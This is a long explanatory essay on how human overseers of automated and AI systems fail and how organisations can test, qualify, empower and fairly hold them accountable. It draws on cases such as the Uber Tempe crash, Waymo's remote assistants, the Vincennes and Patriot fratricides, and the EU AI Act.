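On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at 45 miles per hour when a woman pushing a bicycle started to cross the road ahead. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded its record of where she had been, and it never predicted her path.

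The software recognised the emergency but was designed to wait one second before braking hard, partly in case of a false alarm and partly so that the operator could take over. The operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the car hit and killed the woman.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. An attentive driver could probably have stopped in time. But the NTSB also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes with watching a machine that usually works. The operator had already ridden this route 73 times with the car driving itself. On the last trip, she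 spent nearly a third of the time looking down. Uber had a camera pointed at her seat, and managers said they spot-checked the videos, but the company could not document how often.

Visual Expert, a site on human factors in accidents, calls it surprising that the NTSB put the operator first among the causes, given evidence that attention declines after even short periods of monitoring a highly automated vehicle. The operator was watching television, which is more than a lapse of attention, and she had a clear duty to watch the road. But with 254 operators in Tempe, Uber should have expected some of them to stop watching the road.

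The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the problem 35 years earlier in "Ironies of automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants. She wrote that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask those same people to monitor the machine and take over whatever it cannot do. But when almost nothing happens, even a motivated person can keep watch for only about half an hour. Monitoring therefore gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable, because there is less to see.

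A better design would have relied less on the operator, since software can watch the road all night without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. The Volvo that Uber had converted came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving to prevent interference between the radars. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming perfect sensors, and its system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

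### Losing the skill to take over

Bainbridge also pointed out that people lose skills they do not use. An operator takes over mostly when something unusual has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than someone who does the task every day, but she gets less practice.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found signs of this at four colonoscopy centres in Poland that had started using AI to spot polyps. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the study covered only about three months on each side of the change.

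This was not a randomised trial, so the patients and the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. But the drop is large enough that a hospital should check for a similar one. If the AI fails for a day, patients will depend on whatever unaided skill the doctors have kept. Doctors also use that skill to notice when the AI is wrong, so losing it could lower the catch rate without any sign on the screen.

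### Green's objection

Ben Green's "The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms" (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can buy a poor algorithm, assign an official to check its output and tell the public that a human makes the decision. When something goes wrong, the official gets the blame. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

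Green would instead require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works. The agency would then have to submit its case to public review.

The wording of Article 14 supports its defenders. It requires oversight in addition to the Act's other requirements, particularly for the risks that remain after those have been met, so a provider cannot legally substitute a human checker for an accurate system. It also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which an analyst with twelve seconds per payment cannot do. In practice, much will depend on whether anyone checks that oversight is effective, and Gaube and colleagues concede that regulators have no settled way to do so.

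Gaube and colleagues accept that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, but conclude that organisations should design and evaluate it properly rather than give it up. Their systemic layer addresses part of Green's objection, because safety officers with months of data can detect flaws that no official could see in a single case. Keeping people involved is also practical, because an automatic guard catches only what its designers thought of, while a radiologist may notice that all of a night's scans are upside down.

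None of these replies helps an organisation that has never measured how well its overseers perform. For such an organisation, Green's demand for evidence in advance is reasonable, and a hospital or bank can meet it with a fairly ordinary experiment.

### How to test an overseer

1. **Set the pass mark first.** The deployer estimates the system's error rate and uses the break-even formula to find the lowest useful catch rate, giving more weight to the errors that do more harm. It also chooses what to compare with: the system alone, the person alone, or both.

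2. **Plant realistic errors.** The best ones are mistakes that the system really made during shadow deployment. The set should include both misses and false alarms, since Taib and colleagues found such different reactions to the two. An error that any novice would notice makes the overseer look better than she is.

3. **Keep the working conditions normal.** Overseers use their usual screen on an ordinary shift, with the usual number of cases and interruptions. A quiet room with one case every ten minutes tests a different job.

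4. **Keep errors about as rare as in real use.** In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe explains that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. A test in which 30 per cent of outputs are wrong will therefore probably overstate the catch rate. If real errors are too rare to test at their true frequency, the team can plant more and treat the result as a best case.

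5. **Hide the AI's output in some cases.** As in Cusacovich and colleagues' study, this shows which mistakes people would have made anyway. It also measures their unaided skill.

6. **Count catches and false overrides separately.** A single accuracy figure can hide a serious problem. An overseer who accepts everything will be 98 per cent accurate if the system is, with a catch rate of zero.

A bank with 20 analysts could give each of them 500 payments with ten planted errors, which would take about four hours at 30 seconds a payment. Together they would see 200 errors. A measured catch rate of 60 per cent would then have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, or somewhat more because analysts differ. But ten errors are too few to judge any one analyst. Someone whose true catch rate is 60 per cent could easily catch four or eight, so the bank should not use these results to decide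 who is qualified.

Planted errors must never reach a real patient or customer. A hospital can mix old scans with known answers into the reading list and remove them before anyone acts on the reports. Similarly, airports have long used software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage and then notifies the screener that it was a test. Staff should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. Vehicle operators need to be tested in a simulator or on a closed track. The team should also count unnecessary takeovers there, because sudden braking can injure passengers.

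The deployer should repeat the test after a month, after six months and after every significant update. People are careful with a new system, so the first week's result will probably be the best. If the catch rate falls below the pass mark, the deployer can give overseers fewer cases and better information, or rotate them more often. Another reminder about automation bias is unlikely to help. If the overseers' unaided skill is falling too, the deployer can schedule regular shifts without the AI. If none of that works, it should remove the overseer from the safety case and find out whether the system is still acceptable without one.

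## Qualifying the operator

A bank can test 20 analysts as a group to find out whether its oversight works, but it still has to decide which of them may oversee the AI. A hospital has to make the same decision about its night radiologists, and a fleet company about the staff who assist its vehicles remotely.

A qualification should show that a particular person can do a particular job with the current version of the system. Many certificates show only that someone attended a course or knew the material on the day of a written exam, not whether they would notice at 3 am that the tool had missed a bleed. In the ChatGPT trial, planted errors worsened physicians' results even though the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

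Operators can lose a skill after they pass the qualifying test, and an update can change which mistakes the system makes. A qualification therefore needs repeated tests and a way to withdraw it before it expires. Aviation and nuclear power have the most detailed rules for both.

### Pilots and reactor operators

The US Code of Federal Regulations covers airline captains in several sections, including *Pilot Qualification*, *Proficiency checks* and *Line checks*. It covers nuclear reactor operators in a single part, *Operators' Licenses*.

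| | Airline captain | Reactor operator |
|---|---|---|
| To start | Airline transport pilot certificate and 1,000 hours, usually as an airline first officer | Written exam; operating test on a simulator and in the plant; at least five significant changes to the reactor's state, made as a trainee |
| What the licence covers | Aircraft types for which the pilot has a rating | One named plant, and only the controls listed in the licence |
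| Repeat tests | Proficiency check every 12 months, with another check or a simulator course every 6; a check on an ordinary route every 12 | Operating test every year; written exam in each requalification programme, which lasts up to 24 months |
| Recent practice | Three takeoffs and landings in the type within 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter |
| After a gap | Three supervised takeoffs and landings, one with a simulated engine failure | 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant |
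| Health | Medical exam every year, or every six months from age 40 | Medical exam every two years; drug and alcohol testing |
| Expiry | None, but the pilot may not fly without current checks | After six years, or on leaving the employer |

Pilots must usually be at least 23 to hold a full airline transport pilot certificate (*Eligibility requirements*). First officers can start at 21 with a restricted certificate, according to ALPA, the pilots' union. Many large airlines follow an alternative programme approved by the aviation regulator, which can have different intervals. In June 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) proposed replacing its detailed fitness-for-duty requirements with performance-based ones.

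These licences are specific to a plant, so a reactor operator who moves to another one needs a new licence, even if she has 20 years' experience. If trainees practise on a simulator instead of the reactor, the simulator has to model the plant's most recent load of fuel. The hospital equivalent would be a set of practice scans processed by the current version of the bleed tool.

Operators also rehearse events that they may never face at work. Reactor crews practise responding to a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power every year, and to a malfunction of an automatic control system at least every two years. The section on *Pilot qualification* lets a pilot who has missed the 90-day limit practise the engine failure in a simulator. Someone who oversees a reliable AI system also needs to rehearse rare events.

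A nuclear plant may write and grade its own written exams, but it has to follow the NRC's criteria and get its approval. The NRC can also write and grade the exams itself. A candidate who fails can reapply after two months. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one.

It is hard to know how much these rules contribute to safety. Every airline pilot has a licence, so there is no unlicensed group for comparison, and aircraft have improved too. The exact intervals are probably conventions, so a hospital that copies the 90-day interval has no particular reason to think that 60 or 120 days would be worse.

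### What the rules require of people who work with AI

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It will apply from the same dates in 2027 and 2028 as the oversight rules in Article 14. It doesn't require an exam, set a minimum number of practice hours or say when a qualification expires, so a hospital might think an afternoon's course is enough. An inspector could reply that "necessary" competence must be enough to make oversight effective, and ask what share of the system's errors the overseers catch.

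From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills to use AI with an understanding of its risks. The European Commission later proposed removing this direct duty and instead having the Commission and national governments encourage companies to train staff. The EU then amended the article in 2026, so training policies written before the change may cite the duty in its old form. No version of Article 4 has required anyone to show that an operator can catch a particular system's errors.

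Hospitals already have a better model, called privileging. A medical licence lets a doctor practise medicine, but the hospital decides which procedures she may perform there. Before a surgeon operates with a robot, for example, many hospitals require simulator training and several operations with an experienced colleague watching. They review her results periodically and can withdraw the privilege. A hospital could decide who may use the overnight bleed tool in the same way, and it already has a committee that makes such decisions.

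Since 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, has required people to register and pass the same exam as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing an algorithmic trading strategy, or if they supervise that work day to day. FINRA can therefore hold a named person to account, which it could not easily do if the firm said that its software had made the decision. But the exam is mainly about trading rules, so passing it is weak evidence that someone can test a model or recognise when it has started to fail.

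### Remote staff for driverless vehicles

A driverless taxi may get help from someone in an office hundreds or thousands of miles away. The qualifications that person has to prove depend on whether she drives the car or only gives it guidance.

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the UK government on legal reform, distinguished remote drivers from remote assistants in *Remote Driving* (2023). Anyone who steers, brakes, releases a brake or accelerates from outside the vehicle is a remote driver, even if software does everything else. So is anyone who watches the road in order to step in immediately. The operator in Uber's test car would have been a remote driver if she had been outside it. A remote assistant gives the software information or advice, and the software decides what to do with it.

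The Law Commission proposed banning remote driving beyond the driver's line of sight, unless the vehicle has a safety driver on board or the company has a special order from the government. Companies would later need a licence. The Commission would also prohibit remote driving from abroad until countries agree on how to enforce the law across borders. Remote drivers would get a new defence against criminal charges for problems beyond their control, such as a lost connection.

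These restrictions apply to driving, so a company has a strong incentive to describe its staff as assistants. Waymo does, and the description is mostly accurate. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo reported that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, more than anyone could watch at once. Instead, agents respond when a car sends a request, usually within seconds, and the car can reject the answer.

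One of Waymo's tools arguably counts as driving under the Law Commission's definition. It lets a specially trained agent make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering fixed, to get it out of a fast lane. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had used the tool only in training.

Waymo described how it qualifies these agents in a letter that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published with replies from six other companies:

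- About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. Only the US staff handle crashes and other complex events.
- Every agent needs a driving licence, but those in the Philippines have a Philippine one. Waymo trains them in local US road rules and requires fairly good English.
- Applicants need five years with a clean driving record, and have to pass drug, colour vision and spatial recognition tests.
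- Trainees watch experienced agents, practise on recordings of real events and then work on live requests under supervision. They have to pass a separate test for each type of request, and the software gives them only the tools they have qualified to use.
- Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, until the agent has had more training. Everyone has to recertify every six months.

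On paper, Waymo's programme for qualifying the agents who help its cars is closer to a pilot's qualification than what most hospitals require for an AI tool. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 against an industry guide and found that Waymo followed it. But Waymo has not published its pass marks or how many agents fail, and it declined to publish how often cars ask for help. The small number of agents does not show that requests are rare. If an answer took ten seconds, 70 agents could in theory answer about four million requests a week, or roughly one for every mile the fleet drives.

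### What Congress asked in 2026

Markey, a Democrat, wrote to the seven companies on 3 February. Waymo's safety chief told a Senate hearing the next day that some agents were in the Philippines, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. House Republican Buddy Carter has also raised concerns about remote staff, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

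Markey's office published its findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven companies refused to say how often remote staff step in. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, which makes them remote drivers. The report found no federal standards for remote assistance and called on policymakers to set safety benchmarks. However, Zoox told Markey that it trains its staff to meet a California requirement, and that its federal exemption comes with training and reporting duties.

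Markey's office particularly criticised Waymo's use of foreign licences, because road rules differ between countries. The objection is fair, but a US licence is also weak evidence that an agent is qualified. An agent in Michigan may be helping a car in Los Angeles, and ordinary driving tests don't cover responding to an automated car's requests for help. Waymo's own tests for each type of request would be much better evidence if the company published the results.

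The report also objects to the delay on signals from abroad. Waymo's median delay each way is 250 milliseconds for the Philippines and 150 for the US. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. When an agent takes several seconds to answer, an extra tenth of a second probably matters little. The worst delays would matter more, but Waymo's letter gives only medians.

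In a more worrying case, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But a car can reject wrong advice only if it can detect the error, and it may have requested help because it cannot. In such cases the agent, though never touching the controls, needs judgement almost as much as a driver does.

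Even a perfect remote assistant cannot help when a car fails to detect its own error, because the car won't request help. A safety case should therefore give remote assistants credit only for the kinds of problem that the car reliably detects.

Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the real question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Waymo's crash record covers this combination because remote help is part of its normal service, but it does not show how good the assistants are or what would happen if Waymo gave each of them twice as many cars.

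### Operators with no training

Some people who depend on an AI system will never be trained in it, such as a patient describing her symptoms to a chatbot at home, a bank customer approving an app's suggestion to move his savings, or a passenger asleep in a robotaxi. The EU AI Act excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer, so Article 26 does not require the patient to appoint a competent overseer.

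A person using an accurate chatbot may still not get an accurate answer. In "Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions" (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. Language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, no better than a control group using whatever they normally would. Some chatbot users left out important symptoms, and others did not take up the model's correct suggestion. The models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a provider can find out only by testing them with ordinary people.

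The NRC addressed a similar problem in its new framework for advanced reactors, which it finalised in March 2026 (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). The framework includes plants that stay safe without human help. To qualify under the section on *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, a plant must meet its safety criteria without relying on anyone to act in an emergency, and plausible human mistakes must not be able to disable the safety features it depends on.

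At these plants, a general licence replaces individual licences for operators, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. Operators still need training and exams. If one fails a requalification exam, the plant must take them off duty until they pass a retake.

Both requirements make sense for products that untrained people use:

| User | The system must be safe if the user does nothing | A plausible mistake must not remove the protection |
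|---|---|---|
| Patient with a chatbot | It asks about danger signs, such as a sudden severe headache, without waiting for her to mention them | It refuses to guess a unit: a blood sugar of 10 is high in the units used in Britain and dangerously low in those used in the US |
| Bank customer | Large transfers to a new recipient wait a day, and the bank checks the recipient's name | Pressing "approve" twice does not cancel the wait |
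| Sleeping passenger | The car finds a safe place to stop, even if it loses contact with the remote staff | Leaning on the door handle does not open the door in moving traffic |

A warning is a poor substitute for any of these because it leaves the job to someone who may not read it and often could not act on it. If a bank's safety case lists "the customer confirms the payment" as a safeguard, the examiner should assume it catches nothing until the bank has measured its effect.

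Sometimes design alone cannot make a product safe. If a chatbot is safe only when the user can recognise a wrong insulin dose, the provider should remove dosing advice or sell the product only to clinics, where a trained person can check the doses.

### A model standard for a remote assistant

Suppose a company wants to run shuttle buses without anyone on board and needs remote assistants. The bus stops when it is unsure, shows the assistant its own interpretation of the scene, and asks whether it is right. The assistant cannot steer. A competence standard for this job might look like this:

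| Part | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of failure modes | Passes a test on local traffic rules and the mistakes this software version tends to make | Weak on its own, as the physicians with the 20-hour AI course showed |
| Supervised practice | Completes 40 hours on live requests while a qualified assistant checks each answer before it reaches the bus | Indirect: in the mammography experiment, very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions best, but they had years of practice |
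| Planted errors | In 1,000 recorded requests, corrects at least 45 of 50 wrong interpretations and changes at most 9 of 950 right ones | Good: it measures the task itself, though recordings are less stressful than live work |
| Recent practice | Works at least five shifts every 90 days, and practises rare requests on recordings | Some: doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study found fewer growths without AI after it arrived; nothing supports the exact number |
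| Fitness | Has adequate eyesight, takes random drug and alcohol tests, and can log off when tired without giving a reason | Strong that alcohol and lack of sleep harm attention; much weaker on how long a shift should be |
| Loss | Stops work after a failed test or a dangerous wrong answer, and returns only after retraining and a new test | Mostly custom in aviation and nuclear power |

The planted-error test contains 50 errors because a shorter one would pass too many weak candidates. A candidate who catches 80 per cent of errors on average has about a 5 per cent chance of correcting the 45 or more needed to pass. If the test had only ten errors and a pass mark of nine, the same candidate would have a 38 per cent chance. A strong candidate who catches 95 per cent of errors has about a 96 per cent chance of passing the longer test. At 15 seconds a request, the test takes a little over four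 hours, which the company can spread across a week.

The limit on changing right answers matters because wrong interpretations will be rarer in service than in the test. If the bus is wrong in 2 per cent of its requests, an assistant who only just meets both limits will correct about 18 errors in every 1,000 requests and introduce about nine new ones.

A 90 per cent catch rate is still too low for questions such as whether a school bus has its stop sign out. The company could require two assistants to agree, but the same picture may mislead both. Keeping the shuttle where it is until the school bus has left would be safer, and would delay the shuttle by a few minutes.

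The test also has to change with the software. Zoox gives its remote staff extra training when their tools change or its service area grows. The shuttle company could go further and retest assistants on recordings from each major new version before that version goes into service.

Withdrawing a qualification after every mistake, as Waymo does, may discourage assistants from reporting errors that nobody else has noticed, because they expect to lose shifts. To avoid this problem, US aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. The shuttle company could likewise keep paying an assistant while she retrains if she reported the mistake herself, and treat a mistake that she hid much more severely.

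## Giving the overseer authority without a chain of command

A radiologist who is well qualified to oversee the overnight bleed tool may still hesitate to switch it off at 3 am. She may not know whether she is allowed to, whom to wake, or who will blame her if the tool was working properly. An officer at a missile battery knows most of this before the shift starts, so the armed forces are an obvious place to look for a model.

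A US presidential memorandum on military and intelligence AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control pass. In practice the chain supplies five things that a hospital mostly has to do without:

| What the chain supplies | At a missile battery | On a hospital night shift |
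|---|---|---|
| One line of authority | Each officer answers to one commander, and a named deputy takes over if that commander is out of reach | A clinical lead manages the radiologist, the IT department runs the software, and another office holds the contract |
| Common training | Crews learn the same drills and the same words for orders | An agency doctor may meet the tool for the first time that night |
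| Rules of engagement | Written orders say when the crew may fire and when it must hold | The user manual may not say when to switch the tool off |
| A duty to obey and report | Disobeying a lawful order is a crime, and crews report upwards as a matter of routine | Staff follow reasonable instructions, but reports of near misses depend largely on goodwill |
| Discipline | A commander can punish quickly, and a court martial can imprison | The employer can dismiss, and a professional regulator can suspend a licence, often after months |

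None of this guarantees that the overseer will overrule the AI when she should. Working under a chain of command can also teach her to trust the AI.

### How armed forces assure autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. Developers must test it under realistic conditions and test it again if its behaviour changes, for example through machine learning. The weapon must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

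The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains that this last phrase does not require manual control of the weapon. A human has to assess the surroundings and decide how, when, where and why to use it, and the weapon can then operate by itself.

There is also no agreement on how much judgment is appropriate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one, and whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if it then breaks the laws of war. Even when the chain of command is clear, someone still has to define what the commander approved.

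The directive also exempts some weapons from senior review, including supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden attacks by missiles or aircraft. Their operators may have only seconds to act, so the exemption covers some of the hardest oversight jobs in the armed forces. (The testing requirements still apply.)

NSPM-11, issued on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. In August, before that deadline, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version, so anyone applying the directive should check for a newer one. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the defence secretary how he would limit the risks if an update shortened testing or reduced the scope for human judgment. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right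 and Leaves Unresolved*, point out that NSPM-11 leaves accountability with the military chain of command and gives none to outside regulators.

Congress may put some of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The bill includes four measures that a hospital could also use. It would require a way to intervene in or stop each system, enough monitoring data for the people controlling it, and records of how it selected targets. It would also set up a repository for failures and near misses.

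The Pentagon is also changing its chain of command by setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, that should start work by October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The memo also set a target date of 4 December 2026 for instructing the services on robotics career fields.

The most useful military idea for a hospital comes from an older and much duller document, MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety. Engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, and the result determines who may accept the risk that remains. For a fault that could kill someone, it works like this:

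| How likely the fault is over the system's life | Risk level | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen at some point | High | The service's top acquisition official |
| Unlikely but possible | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| So unlikely that one can assume it won't happen | Medium | The programme manager |

A representative of the people who will use the system must also agree in writing to every high or serious risk. Civilians hold many of these offices, which are not military ranks, so a hospital could copy the arrangement. In the earlier example of the overnight tool, delays badly hurt about one patient a year. A department head trying to save money on night staff should not be able to accept that risk alone.

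For software, the standard combines severity with how much control the software has, much as the FDA's grid does. The most independent software needs the most thorough analysis and testing. If the team skips that work, someone senior has to accept the resulting risk.

The British equivalent for AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers office software as well as weapons. Each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must establish which people are responsible for a system throughout its life. As under the American rules, much depends on whether the named person understands the risk she accepts.

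### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, among the most advanced of its time, combined radar tracks into a single picture. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used.

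Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, which recovered the data Aegis had recorded. The data showed a plane climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but the crew told the captain it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. One operator had seen a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment pointed at the airport. The big screens did not show whether a plane was climbing or descending, so someone had to read its altitude on a small display, wait, and read it again.

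An officer called out that the plane might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the warning. The captain had also told his superior elsewhere in the Gulf that he intended to fire, and the superior agreed, relying on the ship's reports. The captain made his decision less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had followed the same plane and concluded that it was no threat, but he was the junior captain and did not intervene.

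The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed. It blamed stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack interpret new information to fit that expectation. Fogarty recommended a letter of censure for one officer, but his superiors rejected even that. The Navy was investigating itself, and its public report did not reveal that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters, a fact the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged in 1992.

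That ship had all five benefits of a chain of command, but asking a superior for approval added little protection because he had no independent information about the plane. Asking a second person only adds delay unless that person looks at the evidence. A hospital makes the same mistake if its night radiologist has to phone a manager at home who can see neither the scan nor the tool.

### Patriot, 2003

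Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The software had classified the plane as a radar-homing missile.

The British board of inquiry found several causes. Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery was still waiting for its communications equipment and had no direct link to the wider air picture. The crew had about a minute to decide, and it did what it had been trained to do, which was to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

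Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in an F/A-18. The system had reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning that the crew should prepare to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The chain of command had acted promptly, but nobody in it had considered what the order would do in automatic mode.

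The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in its review of Patriot's performance that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had engaged only nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly flights for each missile, even a very small error rate is dangerous. If the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to support it.

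A Patriot battery that guards a base is the kind of weapon that Directive 3000.09 can exempt from senior review.

The two disasters show that obedience and discipline are poor protection against a misleading display or an hour of training that taught the wrong habit. They cannot show how often a chain of command helps, because nobody publishes a list of the planes that crews correctly left alone. Hospitals and banks can do without most of the discipline, but they should have a named person accept the risk, write the rules in advance, and make reporting a habit.

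### What civilians have instead

Licensed doctors have a professional duty to put patients first, which gives them a solid reason to ignore a software flag they think is wrong. But a doctor's authority covers only her own patients, so it usually does not let her switch off software that her colleagues are also using. Most bank analysts have no comparable licence.

An overseer's authority to stop a system can conflict with the employer's instruction to clear the queue. Employers can easily write that authority into a job description, and the EU AI Act will require deployers to give overseers the authority they need. But an analyst who stops a payment model on a Friday afternoon and delays 4,000 wages will want to know which instruction comes first. British law protects employees who take reasonable steps to protect themselves or others from serious and imminent danger. However, an employee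 who relies on this protection may have to persuade a tribunal months later, and it is harder to apply to harms such as a frozen bank account.

Giving the overseer formal authority is not enough. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in practice overturn its output.

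The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, makes named executives responsible for specific areas of a bank. Regulators approve each senior manager in advance, a written statement sets out her responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing that every important area has an owner. When the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulators can fine or ban her if they prove that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

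In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not get into their accounts. Its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on assurances from the company that built and ran the platform. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 because he had not done enough to check that the supplier was ready. An executive who signs for an AI system on the provider's word runs a similar risk.

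The regime helps before an incident, because an executive who could lose her career has a good reason to ask for evidence. It helps much less during an incident at 3 am, when she is asleep and her statement of responsibilities doesn't cover whether the analyst on duty may stop the system.

**A licensed company.** The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) goes furthest in moving responsibility away from the individual. It creates three roles:

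- The authorised self-driving entity is a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally. It needs a good reputation, enough money and the competence to do the job, and a public register gives its name.
- The user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who could drive but is not driving. While the authorised feature is on, she has immunity from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. She remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance.
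- The no-user-in-charge operator is a licensed operating company for journeys without such a person. It has general responsibility for detecting problems on the way and responding to them.

If the vehicle needs the user-in-charge to take over, it issues a "transition demand". The government must write rules to ensure that she can perceive the demand, even if she has a disability, and has enough time to prepare. The vehicle must continue to drive safely in the meantime and alert her again when the time runs out. She then loses her immunity, but the vehicle must still handle the situation safely if she does not respond.

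This is a far better arrangement than the one in Uber's test car, which relied on its operator to act in time. However, a safety driver in such a car would still get no immunity, because the Act does not count a vehicle as travelling autonomously while somebody watches it in order to step in immediately. The person with the dullest and most demanding kind of oversight therefore keeps a driver's full liability. The Act also makes companies responsible without specifying which of their employees may stop a vehicle, so a company could satisfy the regulator even if its remote assistants did not know whether they had that authority.

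### Who takes the blame

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who had little control over an accident can take the blame for it, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because a light in the control room went out, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the early blame still fell on the operators. The Tempe crash fits the pattern too, since the operator pleaded guilty and Uber faced no charges, though she had been watching television.

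Elish draws on case studies, so she cannot say how often this happens. It did not happen after Flight 655, when nobody was punished and the captain of the *Vincennes* later received a medal for his time in command. A strong institution may protect its people so well that nobody answers for the mistake. A plan for the overseer's authority has to prevent both this and the outcome Elish describes.

Punishing overseers can also make them worse at their job. Suppose leaving a faulty tool running does 50 times as much harm as stopping a good one. The hospital should then want the overseer to stop the tool whenever the chance of a fault is above 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent.

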